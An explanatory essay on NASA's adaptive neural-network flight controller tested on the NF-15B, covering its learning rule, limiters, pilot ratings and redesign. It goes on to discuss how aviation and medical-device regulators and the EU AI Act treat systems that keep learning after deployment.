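The engineers of NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System could watch every parameter of its neural network on a screen, because they had built the network to change in flight. They hoped it could adjust to a damaged aircraft fast enough to help the pilot land. From 2006 they tested this on a modified F-15 fighter, simulating a failure to cause concept drift and see whether parameter drift would correct it.

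### What the network adjusted

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a controller with a fixed part and a learning part. The fixed part calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. It works out the necessary control-surface movements from a simplified model of the F-15, and then corrects for any difference between the desired and actual motion. The network adds a further correction:

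correction = W₁·(input 1) + W₂·(input 2) + …

This is a weighted sum with no hidden layer. It has seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw (turning the nose sideways). Some weights in effect raise or lower the fixed controller's gains, while others link two axes, for example by feeding roll commands into the pitch correction. The weights change 80 times a second:

change in W = −G·(error × input + L·|error|·W)·(time step)

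G sets the learning speed. The first term in the bracket reduces the tracking error, and the second is a form of leakage. The designers also added dead zones and a limit on each weight, so the network had all three standard protections against bursting. They set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated flight without a failure.

### Limiting the network's commands

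The network ran on a single computer with no backup. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the worst case as a "hardover", in which a fault drives a control surface rapidly to one side and keeps it there. Their first monitor restored conventional control whenever the aircraft's motion left a permitted range. In simulation it acted too late, disconnecting the network at 6 g, after which momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

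They therefore added a "floating limiter" on the network's output. A window surrounds the current command and follows it slowly. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter holds it there and stops the learning. After a tenth of a second at the edge in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the system disconnects the network. With the limiter, the same simulated fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

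The limiter mainly restricts how fast the command changes. With one of the jammed-surface settings, the pitch window could drift by 90 degrees per second squared every second. A command growing at that rate would reach the outer limit of 300 degrees per second squared in just over three seconds without touching the window's edge. The engineers also chose separate drift rates for each type and size of simulated failure, which nobody could do for a real accident.

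Charts in the control room showed every weight live. In one simulator test of a later version of the network, four yaw weights kept growing throughout, although the aircraft was healthy and its dynamics had not changed. The weights stayed too small for this drift to matter.

### What the pilots found

The team simulated two kinds of failure on the F-15. The first changed how the canards, small extra wings near the front, responded to the angle of the oncoming air. They normally moved with that angle to keep the aircraft stable, and changing their response made it less stable in pitch. The second froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced half the expected pitching force and a strong roll.

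In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report how two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. The pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and used a gunsight to track one through a 3 g turn. The table gives some of their ratings for precise tracking with the frozen stabilator.

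| Task and angle of the frozen surface | Pilot | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation, normal angle | A | 3 | 3 |
| Formation, normal angle | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| Formation, 2° from normal | A | 3 | 2 |
| Formation, 2° from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| Turn, 4° from normal | A | 4 | 5 |
| Turn, 2° from normal | B | 2.5 in pitch, 3 sideways | 6 in both |

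Adaptation often made handling worse. Pilot B experienced *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which a pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft and amplify the motion they are meant to stop. The network worked better with the canard failure. Both pilots found that it improved pitch control in the turn, though pilot B again found sideways control worse.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because the pilots were learning too. Pilot A rated precise tracking a 5 when he first flew with the frozen stabilator without adaptation, and a better 3 on a later flight with the same failure, still without adaptation. Bomben and colleagues describe the change from the first flight to the adaptive one as a marked improvement, but practice alone could explain it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes also report that the pilots had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to cancel the roll.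 This correlated pitch and roll in the data, so the pilots' habits may also have affected what the network learned.

### How the network caused an oscillation

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a linear model of the aircraft. In one of the two bad formation flights, a single weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into pitch caused most of the strange roll response. Setting it to zero restored a normal roll response but brought back unwanted pitching. Moving a roll weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

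The network never made that change because the roll errors stayed within its dead zone, the range in which errors are too small to start any learning. Formation flying mostly requires pitch corrections, and roll errors remained small even during the roll oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but it would also have made the network adapt more to harmless errors.

No weight exceeded its limit during these flights. Limits on individual weights therefore don't guarantee good handling, which also depends on how the weights combine. Testing every combination, with each of the 23 weights set only to its lowest or highest value, would take 8.4 million runs, or 16 years on one simulator at a minute per run.

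### The redesigned network

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the choice of inputs. One input was the fixed controller's correction, which comes from the same error that drives the learning. The correction and the error usually had the same sign, so that input's weight kept growing in one direction and raised the controller's gain. Commands also took 50 to 60 milliseconds to travel between the network and the flight computer. With that delay, a high gain causes oscillations, which increase the error and make the weight grow even faster.

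The new version used the desired motion as an input instead. It had one dead zone per axis, not one per weight, and it learned more slowly during large inputs:

reduced G = G / (1 + BᵀRB)

where B is the list of inputs and R sets the strength of the effect. (Recursive least squares has a similar denominator.) The redesign also multiplied each weight by a constant slightly below 1 at every step. If that constant were 0.999, an idle weight would halve in about nine seconds, so the network would gradually lose its correction for permanent damage unless new errors renewed it.

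In a test of rapid banking with the left stabilator frozen, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation and 7 with the second network. The first network did no better than no adaptation. Average ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the second. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

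The redesign shows that adaptation could help with a failure the engineers had studied for years, but it is weaker evidence that adaptation could help with unexpected failures. Bomben and colleagues concede that the amount of tuning the first system needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

### Better stability from weights that never settled

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the strongest measurements in favour of adaptation. He calculated stability margins from flights in which the canards moved the wrong way. The table converts his gain margins into the percentage by which the control gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. A canard multiplier of 1 is normal.

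| Canard multiplier | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% |

The network helped most when the failure was severe. However, these figures describe an aircraft with the network's weights held at their average over one manoeuvre, and in flight the weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a rapid series of stick movements at the −1.50 setting, one weight reached its limit and the control gain rose further. A higher gain improved tracking but reduced the margin against fast oscillations, and it could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The network did not measure this margin, so it would have responded only after oscillations began.

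The weights were also a poor gauge of the damage, even though an engineer could read the change in θ exactly. One of the four main pitch weights changed consistently in proportion to the failure, but the others did so less clearly, and ordinary manoeuvres moved all four.

In slides on the project, Bosworth notes that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The pilots' ratings revealed the handling problem.

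### Confidence in a learning network

Two groups built monitors that could have given an earlier warning and tested them in simulation. Gupta and Schumann's tool, described in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, uses the training history and the current weights to calculate a band around the network's output that should contain the correct value with 95 percent probability.

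In a healthy simulated F-15, the band widened after a pilot command and narrowed again as the network converged. With a stuck control surface, the band was much wider, and near the limit of stability the output also oscillated widely. These changes are a useful warning, but Gupta and Schumann present only three runs and do not check whether the bands contain the correct value 95 percent of the time. A wide band also doesn't show what caused it to widen.

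Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, studied an earlier network from the same project, which learned the difference between two estimates of the aircraft's behaviour. They argue that no single signal is enough and propose three monitors:

- A novelty detector draws a boundary around normal data and flags points outside it. It uses the size and duration of a departure to separate failures from passing disturbances.
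- A stability monitor follows a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that should fall as learning converges.
- A "validity index" attaches a measure of confidence to each output.

The novelty detector can help detect concept drift, although a failed sensor can also produce readings that look new. The stability monitor tracks the parameters, but it suits only a network that learns from each reading as it arrives. For a network that learns from stored batches, Liu, Cukic and colleagues use the validity index instead.

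### The position in civil aviation

Civil regulators do not yet have an established way to approve a network that learns in flight. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI and opened a three-month consultation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal concerns AI that assists people or works in a team with them. According to Aviacion al Dia's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, can continue after the aircraft takes off.

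EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, bases it on the agency's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The levels describe how the AI shares tasks with people, so they don't settle the question of adaptive models.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after release, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Detailed certification work has concentrated on learned AI. This focus is understandable after the F-15 trials, which kept pilots, engineers and a conventional controller ready to take over.

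### Change control plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have gone further towards permitting change, mostly by approving it in advance. A 2022 US law lets the manufacturer of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan should have three parts.

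| Part of the plan | What the maker describes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends, such as retraining on new patients or accepting images from another scanner |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set beforehand |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the maker will control the risks |

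The device must keep its intended use. The protocol also covers how the maker will inform users and monitor the updated device on real patients.

Most AI devices are "locked", meaning the same input always gives the same output until the maker releases a new version. A checksum is enough to test these devices for parameter drift. A plan can also cover automatic updates, including different updates at different sites. Outcomes are then harder to monitor, because one bad version may barely change the pooled figures. If 99 hospitals have an error rate of 10 percent and one has a rate of 30 percent, the average is 10.2 percent, assuming equal numbers of patients.

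A moving reference can hide a gradual decline here too. If a plan lets each version detect up to two percentage points fewer cases than the one before, five updates could reduce the share of cases a device detects from 90 to 80 percent without any version failing a test.

Some authorised medical devices already change their parameters in use, if a handful of personal settings counts as a model. The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from the patient's body weight and adapts its dosing to their blood sugar. It is much less certain whether any authorised device retrains a neural network in service. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices includes names, makers and dates, but does not show whether a device's parameters change after sale.

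### Learning systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, among them many medical devices and tools for hiring or credit decisions. Three of its articles bear on systems that keep learning after sale. (Aviation is mostly outside their direct reach. Article 108 instead requires aviation rules to take the Act's technical requirements into account, which is one reason for EASA's proposals.)

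Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs. This applies to a credit model that rejects a group of applicants and so never receives data showing that they would have repaid, but it applies less clearly to the hospital model whose forecasts prompt treatment. The first forecast was not biased, so a provider could read the article as not covering it, although retraining on the outcomes damages the model.

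Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles the American plan. But a provider can't list the future values of a million weights, so it has to describe a procedure, a range of performance, or both.

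Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, following a written plan.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

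### What the rules leave open

The American and European rules require evidence that a monitor can often supply, but they leave the numbers to the maker and the reviewer.

| Rule | What a monitor can measure | What the rule doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Which version is running, and its accuracy where outcomes are known | One pass mark for all devices |
| Article 15, feedback loops | The effect of outputs on later data, if some comparable cases escape that effect | How large an effect is acceptable |
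| Article 43, changes fixed in advance | Whether θ has changed, and whether performance is within the declared range | How narrowly the provider must describe the changes |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Error rates, once outcomes arrive | The false-alarm rate and detection delay |

Article 72 doesn't specify an acceptable detection delay. There are good reasons not to set one number in a law that covers both insulin pumps and hiring software, but the choice has large effects. Suppose a device misses 10 percent of cases and drift raises this to 15 percent. A CUSUM tuned to that change, with a guaranteed average of at least a year between false alarms, needs about 730 confirmed cases to detect it. A maker that receives 20 confirmed cases a day would detect the drift in about five weeks. A hospital that confirms one case a day could use a lower threshold for the same guarantee, but it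 would still need about 480 days.

Access to the weights is also limited. An independent body assessing a system under the AI Act can obtain the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other means of checking have proved insufficient. The Act gives hospitals and employers that use the system no general right to see them, so they depend on the provider's records to learn whether θ has changed.
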